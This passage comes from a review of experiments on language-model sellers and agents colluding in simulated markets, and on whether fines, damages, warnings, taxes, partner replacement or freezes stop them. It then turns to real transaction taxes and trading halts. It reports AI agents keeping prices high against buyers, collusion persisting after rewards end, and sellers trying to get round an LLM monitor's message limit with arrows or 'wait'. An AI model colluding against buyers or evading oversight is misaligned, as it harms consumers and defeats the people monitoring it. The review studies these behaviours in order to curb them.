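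Even the contribution of the fines is uncertain, because the enforcement regime and the written prohibition also differed in what firms were told. The prohibition was the same text every round, while the enforcement notices included a statement that the firm was under review, what had caused concern and how to change its output. A language model might follow such advice even if nobody ever collected a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead argue that the prohibition failed because it had no consequences attached, whereas the enforcement regime changed the firms' incentives. Sending the same notices without taking any money would test whether the fines were needed.

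Riemer and colleagues found weak evidence that the wording matters. In their market, the profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.28 when the model was told that its behaviour would be monitored, but only to 0.39 when a second copy of the model, acting as a "warden", set actual fines. With 20 runs per condition, the margins of error are too wide to establish that the warning worked better than the fines, or that either worked.

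### Division is not the same as a high price

The more serious problem is that the tier depends on how the firms divide their output between the two products, not on how much they sell or what buyers pay. The table gives per-round figures for four possible outcomes in this market. In the last row, the firms restrict their output as much as the perfect cartel does but keep the two products in competitive proportions.

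| Outcome | Units per firm (cheaper, dearer) | Price | Firms' joint profit | Buyers' gains | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 47, 27 | 63.33 | 2,889 | 2,689 | 0 |
| Perfect cartel | 60, 0 | 70.00 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 4 |
| The split Lin and colleagues observed | 80, 5 | 57.50 | 2,875 | 3,613 | 4 |
| Undivided cartel | 38, 22 | 70.00 | 3,164 | 1,800 | 0 |

The split that GPT-4o usually settled on counts as severe collusion, although buyers pay less and the firms earn slightly less than under competition. It doesn't meet the definition of collusion used here, because the firms don't jointly gain. It also doesn't resemble a cartel held together by threats, whose members are tempted to sell more. A firm selling 80 units of its main product and 5 of the other could raise its profit from 1,438 to 1,691 by cutting the main product to 57.5 units. The firms seem to have specialised in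 what they made cheaply and then produced too much of it. The split was roughly even when costs were equal, which also fits this explanation, because a cartel could divide the products just as easily in that case.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge the overproduction but still see a danger to buyers. A firm that has a product almost to itself can later discover that selling less is more profitable, and in some runs with wider exploration the firms did move toward selling less. A divided market may therefore be an early sign of high prices, even when it isn't evidence that prices are already high.

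By contrast, the undivided cartel harms buyers as much as the perfect cartel does, but its tier is 0. The firms could also avoid the enforcement program. Two of the program's four warning signs are specialisation and concentration, which also make up the tier, and both would be at competitive levels. The firms' quantities would be no more alike than under competition. Only the first sign, a sudden change by both firms together, might reveal the cartel, and the firms could avoid it by reducing output gradually.

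This overlap makes the fall in the tier less impressive. Firms received notices to diversify, the program fined them if they did not, and the tier then measured whether they had. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had also chosen their rules in pilot runs, partly by how well the rules reduced severe tiers, although they fixed the rules before collecting the main results. The experiment shows convincingly that language-model firms will stop dividing a market when an enforcer penalises division, but it does not show that they stop overcharging.

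### The missing prices

Average prices and output would largely settle the question, but the paper reports neither, and it gives no figure for buyers' surplus. Such figures are not unusual in this field. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) compares the output of five GPT-4 firms with the competitive level and finds that the four largest produced less than that level in all three of its experiments. An extended version of the study by Lin and colleagues, which uses newer models, plots buyers' surplus alongside concentration.

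Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run without rules, 76,711 with the written prohibition and 66,815 under enforcement. They also report a "profit excess" of 26.6 without rules and 22.1 under enforcement. These large values match a comparison of profit from a whole run with competitive profit from a single round, so they do not show that the firms earned more than they would have under competition.

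The paper does not state the number of rounds in its own runs, which a fairer comparison would need. The notice quoted above shows there were at least 25. If there were exactly 25, the firms without rules earned 3,193 a round, about 43 per cent of the way from competition to a perfect cartel. If there were 28 or more, they earned less than competing firms would have, even though half of their runs counted as severe collusion. In that case many of them were probably overproducing as GPT-4o did, and a regime that moved them towards the competitive proportions could have raised prices.

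The fall in profit under enforcement doesn't establish that prices fell, because it seems to include the fines, and the paper gives no total for them. At the $200 minimum, the 427 fines would average about $950 a run. If each fine had taken a full round of competitive profit, they would average about $6,850 a run, or roughly half of the fall in profit compared with the market without rules. The rest could come from lower prices, rounds lost to suspension, or poor output choices made to satisfy the program.

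Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also do not report how often the program flagged firms that were competing. At least 34 runs ended at tier 1 despite an earlier sanction, which may have corrected the firms' behaviour or may have been a false alarm. The first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average, when firms that had been told to "explore many different allocation strategies" were probably still experimenting. The $1,442 fine is also doubtful, because if the 100 per cent rate already applied in that round, the firm had earned almost exactly what it would have earned by competing, and the program had fined it for something other than a collusive profit. A run with scripted firms that always choose the competitive quantities would show how many such firms the program sanctions.

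### Stated limits and a related trial

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. They propose trying to exploit the rules to find loopholes, then closing these in new versions. Every sanction goes into a permanent public log, which would help others trace a failure to the rule that caused it. They also call for trials with three or more firms, direct communication between firms and a wider range of models. They do not discuss the possibility that specialised firms were charging less than competitors would.

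No direct replication appears to have been published. The warden trial by Riemer and colleagues is the closest, though it differs in most details. The firms set prices instead of quantities, a language model, not a fixed program, decides the fines, and no firm is suspended. Fines had only a minor effect with two firms or three, and under some instructions to the firms they did not reduce collusion at all. The fines usually came to a few per cent of total profit, far below the 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit in the other experiment, so they may have been too small to deter the firms.

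Riemer and colleagues say that profits stayed above the competitive level in both results. According to the published figures, this is not true of the quantity market if profits are counted after fines. The total of 66,815 over at least 25 rounds is at most 2,673 a round, and two competing firms would have earned 2,889 a round.

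## Language-model sellers when payoffs change or partners are replaced

A transaction tax changes what sellers earn, and a participant freeze changes who is in the market. Several experiments with language models have made one of these changes without using a tax or a freeze. In one, charging sellers a fee for overpricing brought prices close to the competitive level. In another, a flat penalty had no clear effect on agents that had already begun to collude. Replacing one colluding partner often interrupted the collusion only briefly, and in a small market trial it raised prices.

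### Two wordings, two price levels

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the market used by Calvano and colleagues, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Each seller received up to 100 past rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself, but not the demand formula. The sellers could not message each other.

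All sellers had instructions to maximise long-run profit, and only the last few lines differed. One version (the profit wording) added that they "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other (the volume wording) encouraged risky experiments and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each wording and measured the last 50 rounds. Prices were above the Nash price with both wordings but clearly higher with the profit wording, which also brought profits close to the monopoly level. To find out why, they reset some runs to an earlier round and replaced a seller's notes with notes about avoiding a price war. The seller then charged substantially more, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of the cause. Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold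 for GPT-5.2.

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per wording. The difference between the wordings reappeared, but the general overpricing did not. With the profit wording, 76 per cent of runs ended above the Nash price and about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the volume wording, the average price was below the Nash price.

Signs of retaliation also differed between the two models. With GPT-4, a seller whose rival had cut its price by 0.10 charged about 0.010 less in the next round under the profit wording and 0.002 less under the volume wording. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 0.008 and 0.017, so the wording that led to higher prices no longer produced the stronger reaction.

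### Charging for the overcharge

Garra then tried three interventions, with seven runs for each wording. The first was a warning in the instructions that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. The second deducted expected damages from profits without telling the sellers. The third added a seller that drew its price at random between 1.43 and 1.52, which lowered the Nash price for the other two to 1.39.

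| Intervention | Price, profit wording | Price, volume wording | Runs above the Nash price, profit wording | Joint profit, profit wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 7 of 7 | 62 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 6 of 7 | 53 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.432 | 3 of 7 | 47 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | 0 of 7 | 25 |

The last column is estimated from the average prices and the demand formula. It is before damages and leaves out the third seller's profit. Two competing sellers would earn 45, or 28 with the third seller present. By the same method, damages raised buyers' gains from about 48 to 68 a round, close to the 71.5 they would gain under competition.

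Garra's significance tests compare the two wordings within each intervention, so they do not show whether an intervention lowered prices. A simple test of the counts in the table suggests that chance alone would produce a difference as large as seven runs against three about 7 per cent of the time. The evidence for damages is promising but limited, and it comes from a single model.

Damages are based on a seller's overcharge, which is the amount by which its price exceeds the Nash price, multiplied by the units it sells. Each round, the running total of damages shrinks by a tenth and then grows by 15 per cent of that round's overcharge, so at a steady price it settles at one and a half times the overcharge per round. The deduction is this total multiplied by the probability of detection, which is 2 per cent near the Nash price and 66 per cent for a lasting full cartel.

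The table compares the damages with a tax of 0.10 per unit in the same market. It gives each seller's profit per round after the charge, calculated from the formulas.

| Conduct | No charge | Tax of 0.10 per unit | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 22.3 | 21.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.65 | 28.9 | 24.5 | 26.9 |
| Full collusion | 33.7 | 30.2 | 17.4 |

The tax lowers every seller's profit but leaves full collusion much more profitable than competition, which fits the theoretical prediction that such a tax is nearly neutral. Competing sellers pay no damages, while a full cartel pays enough to make collusion less profitable than competition. In the economist Joseph Harrington's model, which Garra adapted, even a fine for collusion does not change the long-run cartel price if the amount is fixed, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

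Even after damages, two colluding sellers that knew the formula could each earn a fifth more than under competition by charging about 1.65, the most profitable price for the pair. The DeepSeek sellers settled well below that price. Their notes contain no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, so they were probably reacting to disappointing profits.

The experiment suggests that charges based on the overcharge can influence language-model sellers that have not been told about them. It supports a tax only by analogy, and the analogy is poor because a tax raises even the competitive price, so sellers who learned from taxed profits would learn to charge more. However, a tax is much easier to administer, because the damages formula requires a regulator to know the Nash and monopoly prices. A regulator that set the Nash price too low would charge honest sellers.

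### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Garra's sellers faced the damages from the start, but a market operator would more often have to act after collusion had begun. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies that situation in a game about checking work, which has no prices or buyers.

In each episode, two agents test separate pieces of computer code, exchange short messages about their results, and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete log. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long and the messages are limited to 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. But an agent earns 10 points for judging its partner's work correctly and another 10 if its partner judges the agent's work correctly. Most of the work is sound, so accepting usually earns more points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive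 when both agents accept.

Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its entire history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. Any difference between the resumed runs therefore comes from that change or from randomness in the models' answers, not from how the collusion began. The study used 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows what percentage of the next four or five episodes were collusive.

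| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Penalty, no explanation | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion. The agents' memories were then enough to sustain it. How long collusion lasts may depend on the task. In a five-history pilot where GPT-6-Luna searched databases, telling the agents that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 episode in 25.

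The penalty is the closest thing in these experiments to a fixed tax per trade. It deducted 10 points for every acceptance made without the complete log, and no agent could receive the complete log, so it applied to every acceptance. Without an explanation, the penalty had no clear effect. Collusion fell in only 6 of the 15 GPT-6-Luna histories, which chance could easily explain.

The penalty may have been too small to end the collusion. Two agents with sound work each earned 20 points if both accepted, or 10 after the penalty, and nothing if both rejected. If only one agent switched to rejecting, it would also have earned 10. The penalty left collusion profitable for the pair and gave neither agent a reason to stop. A larger penalty might have worked, so the result shows only that a modest flat tax can fail to end established collusion, and only by analogy.

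Adding a message that named the violation greatly reduced GPT-6-Luna's collusion, which fell in all 15 histories. This strengthens the suspicion that notices caused much of the effect in the enforcement experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

### A new partner for an old colluder

Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a new agent that had its predecessor's name but no memory. When the reward had stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, so the pair never colluded. The remaining agent still accepted such work in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini.

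If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept it too. Collusion re-formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, whether or not one agent had done so before. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer used a different model.

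This is direct evidence about replacing an agent in this game, but it applies to a market only by analogy. The agents were also less committed to each other than "collusion" suggests. They had learned to trust summaries rather than to protect each other, and after Cahyono removed the message limit, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

When a participant returns from a freeze, both it and its partner still remember colluding. No run included a pause, but in the closest comparison, where nothing changed, collusion continued in most episodes. A freeze might do more if agents remember only recent events. In another pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono limited the agents' memory to the last five episodes once the reward had stopped. They colluded in 6 of the next 25 episodes and in none of the 25 after that. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' study saw the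 past 100 rounds, so a freeze would have to last 100 rounds to clear the collusive prices from their records, and their notes would still remain.

Cahyono also tried replacement in the pricing market, using GPT-6-Luna and the profit wording. In three of five markets, both sellers came to charge between about 1.70 and 2.31, which Cahyono treated as collusion. When neither seller was replaced, both stayed in that range for all of the next ten rounds. When one was replaced with a fresh seller, both prices were in that range in only 9 of 30 rounds across the three markets. Buyers did not benefit, because fresh sellers opened near the highest price allowed, well above the monopoly price. Three markets are too few for a firm conclusion, but they are the most direct evidence here on what happens when a newcomer takes a frozen seller's place.

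### Sellers who do not collude

Garra's third seller brought prices down even though it was not trying to compete, so newcomers can help buyers. Competition explains part of the fall, since the Nash price also fell. The rest is harder to explain, because the two language-model sellers priced below even the new Nash price, which lost them some profit.

A freeze, by contrast, reduces the number of active sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found a price premium of 36 per cent with three patient language-model sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. If the same pattern held during a freeze, stopping one of four sellers would raise the premium considerably. When they paired language models with Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level throughout 1,000 rounds.

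Mixing different language models is a less reliable way to reduce collusion. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran four-seller markets with small models from four companies, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT sellers made no collusive profit because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model ones.

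Adding Gemini to a market tended to increase collusion, and adding Claude tended to reduce it. Gemini usually set the high price, but it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged a few cents less. A monitor that froze the most profitable seller could therefore stop a follower and leave the price leader in place. This is also an inference by analogy, because Lee did not remove any seller during a run.

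*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) is a mathematical analysis of the effect of independent sellers. It uses the market of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues but allows any number of sellers. The lowest price wins the sale, and no price can exceed 1. At the start, no AI seller can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. One seller then switches to a no-regret method, which represents a person who sets prices by hand.

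Suppose that the seller with the lowest profit among N sellers makes this switch. It was earning at most 1/N a round, and switching cannot raise that. Since a no-regret method does at least as well as any fixed price, a fixed price p would not have earned more than 1/N either, so the other sellers' lowest price can exceed p at most 1/(Np) of the time. Adding up these limits over all possible prices gives

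average price ≤ (1 + ln N) ÷ N

The limit is about 0.85 for two sellers, 0.60 for four and 0.33 for ten. If M sellers switch, the price is at most M/e^(M−1), whatever the others do. This upper bound is 0.74 for two switching sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.20 for four.

These limits suggest that freezing the wrong participant would also remove part of what holds prices down. In a market with three independent sellers of this kind, mistakenly freezing one would raise the limit from 0.41 to 0.74, though the actual price may differ from the limit.

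The protection that a single independent seller provides can fail in two cases. If the most profitable seller is the one that switches, the price can stay near 1 however many sellers there are. The price can also stay near 1 if the AI sellers notice the switch and settle on new strategies. Collina and colleagues expect more capable agents to adapt like this, and a language-model seller that can see its rivals' past prices may already be able to do so.

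### Two threats of removal

A freeze might also work as a threat. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 trade metal for five sellers and five buyers over 30 rounds. In a double auction, both sides name prices, and a trade happens when a buyer offers at least what a seller asks. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each trader could trade one lot per round. The sellers could message each other.

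In some sessions, the sellers' instructions included a warning that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. Another language model read their messages, and if it found clear collusion, it permanently limited all the sellers to five characters per message. In other sessions, the chief executive sent sellers a message telling them to maintain healthy profit margins or "be decommissioned". The last two columns of the table are rough estimates from the published averages.

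| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) | Lots traded, of 150 | Buyers' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) | 43 | $410 |
| Oversight | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) | 58 | $800 |
| Chief executive | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) | 23 | $90 |
| Both | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) | 28 | $110 |

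Oversight lowered prices and roughly doubled buyers' gains. But no seller lost its licence, and the limit on messages may have mattered as much as the threat of losing it. Some sellers tried to get round the limit by sending arrows or the word "wait". The experiment provides direct evidence about monitoring combined with restricted communication, but it bears on the threat of a freeze only by analogy.

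Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would balance supply and demand. Cahyono found the same weakness when testing GPT-6-Luna in this auction. No seller could gain by undercutting. Prices did not change at all even after Cahyono erased the sellers' memories, because the sellers could still read the public record of past trades.

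The high prices under pressure from the chief executive may not have been collusion either. According to the message, management would score sellers on the average price of their trades, so refusing low-priced trades was a way to follow instructions. Fewer lots changed hands, and the sellers' total profit did not clearly rise. When the sellers faced both threats, they charged almost exactly the same prices as under the chief executive's threat alone. A freeze may do little to deter such sellers if their owners threaten them with something worse for charging less.

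## Human experiments and real markets

Governments have taxed trades in real financial markets, and exchanges have often halted trading. Economists who studied these episodes measured trading volume, price movements and the bid-ask spread (the gap between the best prices at which a trader can buy and sell), but not collusion. They found that people trade less, move to wherever the tax doesn't apply, and may hurry to sell before a halt. The clearest real case of suspected collusion among dealers, on the American Nasdaq market in the 1990s, ended without a tax or a halt.

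### A Swedish tax that traders could leave behind

In January 1984 Sweden began taxing share trades at 1 per cent of their value, split equally between buyer and seller. It doubled the rate in July 1986. Barr and Sellin, in *Throwing sand in the gears*, trace the tax to the government's need for revenue and to resentment of high pay in finance. Calming the market was a minor motive. The government halved the rate in January 1991 and abolished the tax that December.

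The tax fell on the services of Swedish brokers, so investors could avoid it by using foreign ones. Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, compared trading in the shares of large Swedish companies in Stockholm, London and New York. Stockholm had on average 61 per cent of this trading in 1988, 52 per cent in 1991 and 56 per cent in the year after the tax ended. For Ericsson, the most heavily traded company, it had only 23 per cent in 1989. These figures start four years after the tax began, so they can't show how much business it drove away in total.

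The records of large American institutions show avoidance more directly. When these institutions traded Swedish shares, they paid on average 68 per cent of the full tax in 1987 and 13 per cent in 1990, although the rate had not changed. Swedish investors found it harder to trade abroad, because moving money out of the country cost them three times the tax on buying and selling a share. Campbell and Froot infer that these investors mostly traded less instead.

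In 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds and other debt, at rates of at most 0.015 per cent for each side of a trade. Turnover in the money market fell from about 1,750 billion kronor to 532 billion within a year, and Barr and Sellin attribute much of the fall to the tax. Trading in interest-rate options disappeared. The micro-taxes that Tomašev and colleagues suggest could have a similar effect, because AI agents might also trade often and on thin margins.

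The Swedish transaction tax had no clear effect on volatility. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction taxes and the behavior of the Swedish stock market*, found lower share prices and much less trading, but no clear change in how much prices moved. Barr and Sellin used a statistical model in which the tax rate could affect the size of daily price movements, and fitted it to the Swedish share index from 1975 to 1995. When they assumed that these movements followed a bell curve, the tax seemed to make share prices more volatile and Treasury bill prices less so. Both effects disappeared when they allowed for as many extreme days as these markets actually have.

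Barr and Sellin are generous in considering the Swedish episode about as close to a controlled experiment as economics can come, since they followed one country over time with no untaxed market for comparison. Sweden also lifted its controls on moving capital abroad while the tax was in force, which would have helped trade leave even without the tax.

Britain avoids part of the problem by taxing the legal transfer of ownership in British shares, wherever the trade takes place. Campbell and Froot think this works much better, although investors still switch to untaxed assets that give similar returns. A platform that charges AI agents for each deal on its own system would be in Sweden's position. It would need either to get rival platforms to agree or to control a step in the deal that only it can carry out.

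### Two taxes with a comparison group

France and Italy later adopted taxes that resemble the British one and apply only to shares in large companies. Economists could therefore compare taxed shares with similar untaxed ones, which removes the effect of anything that moved both groups together.

Since August 2012 France has taxed purchases of shares in French companies worth at least €1 billion, initially at 0.2 per cent. The tax applies to what a buyer still holds at the end of the day, so shares bought and sold within a day are not taxed. Market makers' trades are also exempt. The European Central Bank (ECB), in *Recent evidence on taxing financial transactions* (2013), compared taxed French shares with similar Dutch ones that trade on the same exchange, Euronext. Trading volume in the French shares fell by about 10 per cent on the exchange and by about 40 per cent off it, mostly because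 there were fewer very large trades. Neither spreads nor volatility changed significantly for long.

Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, broke these averages down. Trading in the most active shares, for which Euronext pays fast traders to post prices, hardly changed. Volume in the other taxed shares fell by 20 per cent, and trading conditions worsened significantly. High-frequency traders cut their activity by 35 per cent, more than any other group, even though they were effectively exempt. They depend on other people's trading, which had fallen, and wider spreads made their own trades less profitable.

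Colliard and Hoffmann found no support for the hope that such taxes steady the market by driving out noise traders, who trade on no real information. The harm from a thinner market outweighed any benefit from a change in the mix of traders, although ownership did shift towards investors who hold shares for longer. Their result also weakens the earlier inference from the simulation by Dou and colleagues that a tax would change how easily informed traders could collude by driving away noise traders. Nothing in the French evidence suggests that a tax singles out noise traders.

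The French tax also raised less than expected. It brought in €198 million from August to December 2012, a pace of about €475 million a year. The government had projected €1.1 billion.

Other work on France differs mainly over how much trade was lost and for how long. Estimates of the fall in volume range from 10 to 20 per cent in a review published by the French market regulator, AMF (2017). *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* attributes most of the change to investors moving their trades ahead of the tax's starting date, which made the months after it look worse. After allowing for this, it finds little evidence of a lasting fall in trading.

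France raised its transaction tax from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent in April 2025. Trading in the taxed French shares then fell below its level at the start of the year, while trading in smaller, untaxed French companies and in foreign shares stayed above theirs, according to AMAFI's *Financial Transaction Tax* (2025). Spreads widened only briefly, and volatility followed that of other countries. AMAFI represents French financial firms, which oppose the tax. The increase also came within days of the American tariff announcement that shook world markets. Still, the pattern matches the independent studies of 2012.

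In March 2013 Italy began taxing trades in the shares of companies worth more than €500 million, at 0.12 per cent on exchanges and 0.22 per cent elsewhere. It too exempted market makers and trading within the day. Cappelletti, Guazzarotti and Tommasino (2016), in *The stock market effects of a securities transaction tax*, compared about 70 taxed shares with about 170 untaxed ones. They estimate that the tax widened spreads by about half a percentage point and raised volatility by about 10 per cent. They found no clear effect on exchange volume.

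The estimate for spreads looks less solid beside the raw figures.

| Median | Untaxed, before | Untaxed, after | Taxed, before | Taxed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, % of price | 2.10 | 1.30 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Volatility of daily returns, % | 2.04 | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.86 |

Spreads fell by almost the same proportion in both groups, a little under two fifths. The taxed shares appear to have done worse because Cappelletti and colleagues compare changes in percentage points, and the untaxed shares started with spreads nearly eight times as wide. A proportional comparison might have shown almost no difference. Volatility is better evidence of a difference, since it started at the same level in both groups and then fell less in the taxed shares.

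Cappelletti and colleagues also compared companies just above the €500 million line with companies just below it. These companies are much more alike, and the taxed ones again had wider spreads, by about 0.5 points in the first month. The gap is about 0.2 points when each company's spread is compared with its own spread in the month before. That is probably the better estimate, but it rests on as few as 11 companies. The effect on volatility in this comparison was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

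Later studies also disagree. Galvani and Ackman (2021), in *Financial transaction tax, liquidity, and informational efficiency*, found that spreads widened more for medium-sized taxed companies than for large ones, which agrees with the French results. *Curbing the growth of stock trading?* reports no meaningful effect of the Italian tax.

Italian trade moved towards the exchange. The value of off-exchange trades fell by 31 per cent compared with the same months of the previous year, while trade on regulated platforms rose by 9 per cent. Traders had a reason to switch, because the tax rate on exchange trades was about half the rate on off-exchange trades. Coelho, who studied avoidance of both taxes, also describes investors changing when they traded and turning to other instruments.

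| | Sweden, 1984–91 | France, 2012 | Italy, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate on shares | 1%, then 2% per trade | 0.2% of net purchases | 0.12% on exchange, 0.22% off it |
| Comparison | Same market over time | Similar Dutch shares | Untaxed smaller companies |
| Exchange volume | Large fall | Down about 10% | No clear change |
| Spreads | – | Little changed in the busiest shares | Wider, by a disputed amount |
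| Volatility | No clear effect | No clear effect | Up about 10% by one method |
| Trade elsewhere | Much of it in London and New York | Off-exchange trade down about 40% | Off-exchange trade down 31% |

None of these results shows whether dealers competed more or less. Spreads can be wide because dealers are colluding or because it has become harder to find someone to trade with, and the studies include no test to distinguish between these causes.

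### What simulations and laboratories had predicted

Simulations of transaction taxes predate the French and Italian taxes, and their results conflicted. In most of the simulations, some traders (fundamentalists) buy what looks cheap, while others (chartists) follow price trends. The chartists make prices swing, so a tax can calm the market if it drives them out.

In *The effectiveness of Keynes–Tobin transaction taxes when heterogeneous agents can trade in different markets*, Westerhoff and Dieci (2006) let traders choose between two markets. When only one market had a tax, speculators left it and it became more stable, while the other became less stable. When both had a tax, both became more stable. In *Using an artificial financial market for assessing the impact of Tobin-like transaction taxes*, by contrast, Mannaro, Marchesi and Setzu (2008) found that a tax reduced volume and made prices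 more volatile. Their traders had limited funds, and some traded at random.

In *Some effects of transaction taxes under different microstructures*, Pellizzari and Westerhoff (2009) offered a way to reconcile such results by simulating similar traders in two kinds of market. In one, traders could deal only with each other through a shared list of orders. A tax thinned out the list, so each order moved the price further, and this cancelled the benefit of having fewer speculators. In the other, specialist dealers stood ready to trade any amount, so the price impact of an order didn't depend on how many others were trading, and the tax made prices steadier.

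Laboratory experiments with people support some of the simulation results. In *The economic consequences of a Tobin tax*, Hanke, Huber and colleagues (2010) had participants trade currency in two markets. When the experimenters taxed one market, trade moved to the other, as it had from Stockholm to London. In *Market microstructure matters when imposing a Tobin tax*, Kirchler, Huber and Kleinlercher (2011) repeated the experiment with and without market makers. Taxing one market raised its volatility without market makers and lowered it with them, as in Pellizzari and Westerhoff's simulations. But taxing both markets had no significant effect on volatility in either case, whereas Westerhoff and Dieci had predicted that both markets would become less volatile.

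The field results agree with the simulations on the simpler points. Volume usually fell, trade moved to where the tax was lower, and the shares with the most reliable dealers were harmed least. Volatility did not fall as promised. It showed no clear change in Sweden or France and may have risen slightly in Italy. Of the three simulations, the one in which the tax's effect depended on market structure fits these results best, but because France and Italy exempted market makers, nobody has really tested the conditions under which it predicts a bad outcome.

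In *Can a Financial Transaction Tax Prevent Stock Price Booms?*, Adam, Marcet and colleagues (2015) modelled a market in which investors' beliefs drive occasional booms and busts. The tax made the booms smaller but more likely, and Adam and colleagues conclude that it remains undesirable.

The traders in these simulations and laboratory experiments all competed with each other, and none of the designs gave them a shared profit to protect. The limited agreement between these results and evidence from real markets therefore gives no reason to trust a simulation of a tax on colluding traders.

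### Halts and the rush to sell

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5 per cent move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on the first trading day, 4 January. On 7 January it reached the 7 per cent limit within half an hour of the market opening. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening, after four days of trading.

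Many observers blamed the magnet effect, by which the prospect of a halt pulls the price towards the level that triggers it. Suppose the index is down 4.5 per cent and an investor wants to sell some shares by the end of the day. Without a breaker she might wait for a recovery, but a halt could leave her unable to sell, so she sells now. Others who reason the same way push the loss to 5 per cent, which triggers the halt. When trading resumed in China after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, which made the rush worse.

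*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives this effect without assuming any panic. Its model has two kinds of investor, optimists and pessimists, and the optimists borrow to hold more shares. Nobody can adjust a holding during a halt, so the optimists avoid entering one with borrowed money. They must sell to the pessimists, and the price at the halt falls to what the pessimists will pay. Because everyone foresees this, the price is lower and more volatile even before the halt, and the chance of hitting the limit is higher than it would be without the limit. That chance rises further as the price nears the limit.

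The Chinese episode fits the theory but can't confirm it, because it provides only two days of data, there was no comparable market without a breaker, and plenty of bad news would have led people to sell anyway. The American experience is less alarming. In March 2020 share prices fell by 7 per cent on four days and set off a 15-minute halt each time, but the fall never reached the next limit of 13 per cent. The wider gap between the limits and the support that governments and central banks were announcing may both have helped, and their effects are hard to separate.

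Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, matched each halt in a single share with a control period in which trading had continued despite a similar price movement at the same time of day. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230 per cent higher than after the control periods, and volatility was 50 to 115 per cent higher. The halts did not calm trading, but they may not have caused all the extra activity, since exchanges tend to stop trading in a share when they expect important news about it.

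### Stopping one participant

The closest equivalent to a participant freeze in real markets is the kill switch, which lets an exchange or broker cancel one firm's orders and block new ones. European rules require trading venues to have one, and American rules require brokers to have controls that stop faulty orders before they reach the market. The example most often cited in support of such controls is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $460 million after its faulty software sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

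Kill switches show that cutting off one automated trader is technically feasible. They provide little evidence on collusion, because they respond to signs of malfunction, such as too many orders or too large a position. Two dealers who quietly kept their spreads wide would not trigger one. A firm whose software has failed is also usually glad to be stopped, so the switch doesn't have to deter anyone.

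The evidence on market-wide halts applies only partly to a freeze on a single participant. Other traders have no reason to rush to exit their positions before the freeze, and may not even know it is coming. But a participant that can see its own score approaching the limit has an incentive to act early, and might trade as much as possible before it is frozen. An operator could reduce this incentive by keeping the exact threshold secret, but participants would then find it harder to learn which conduct to avoid.

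### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

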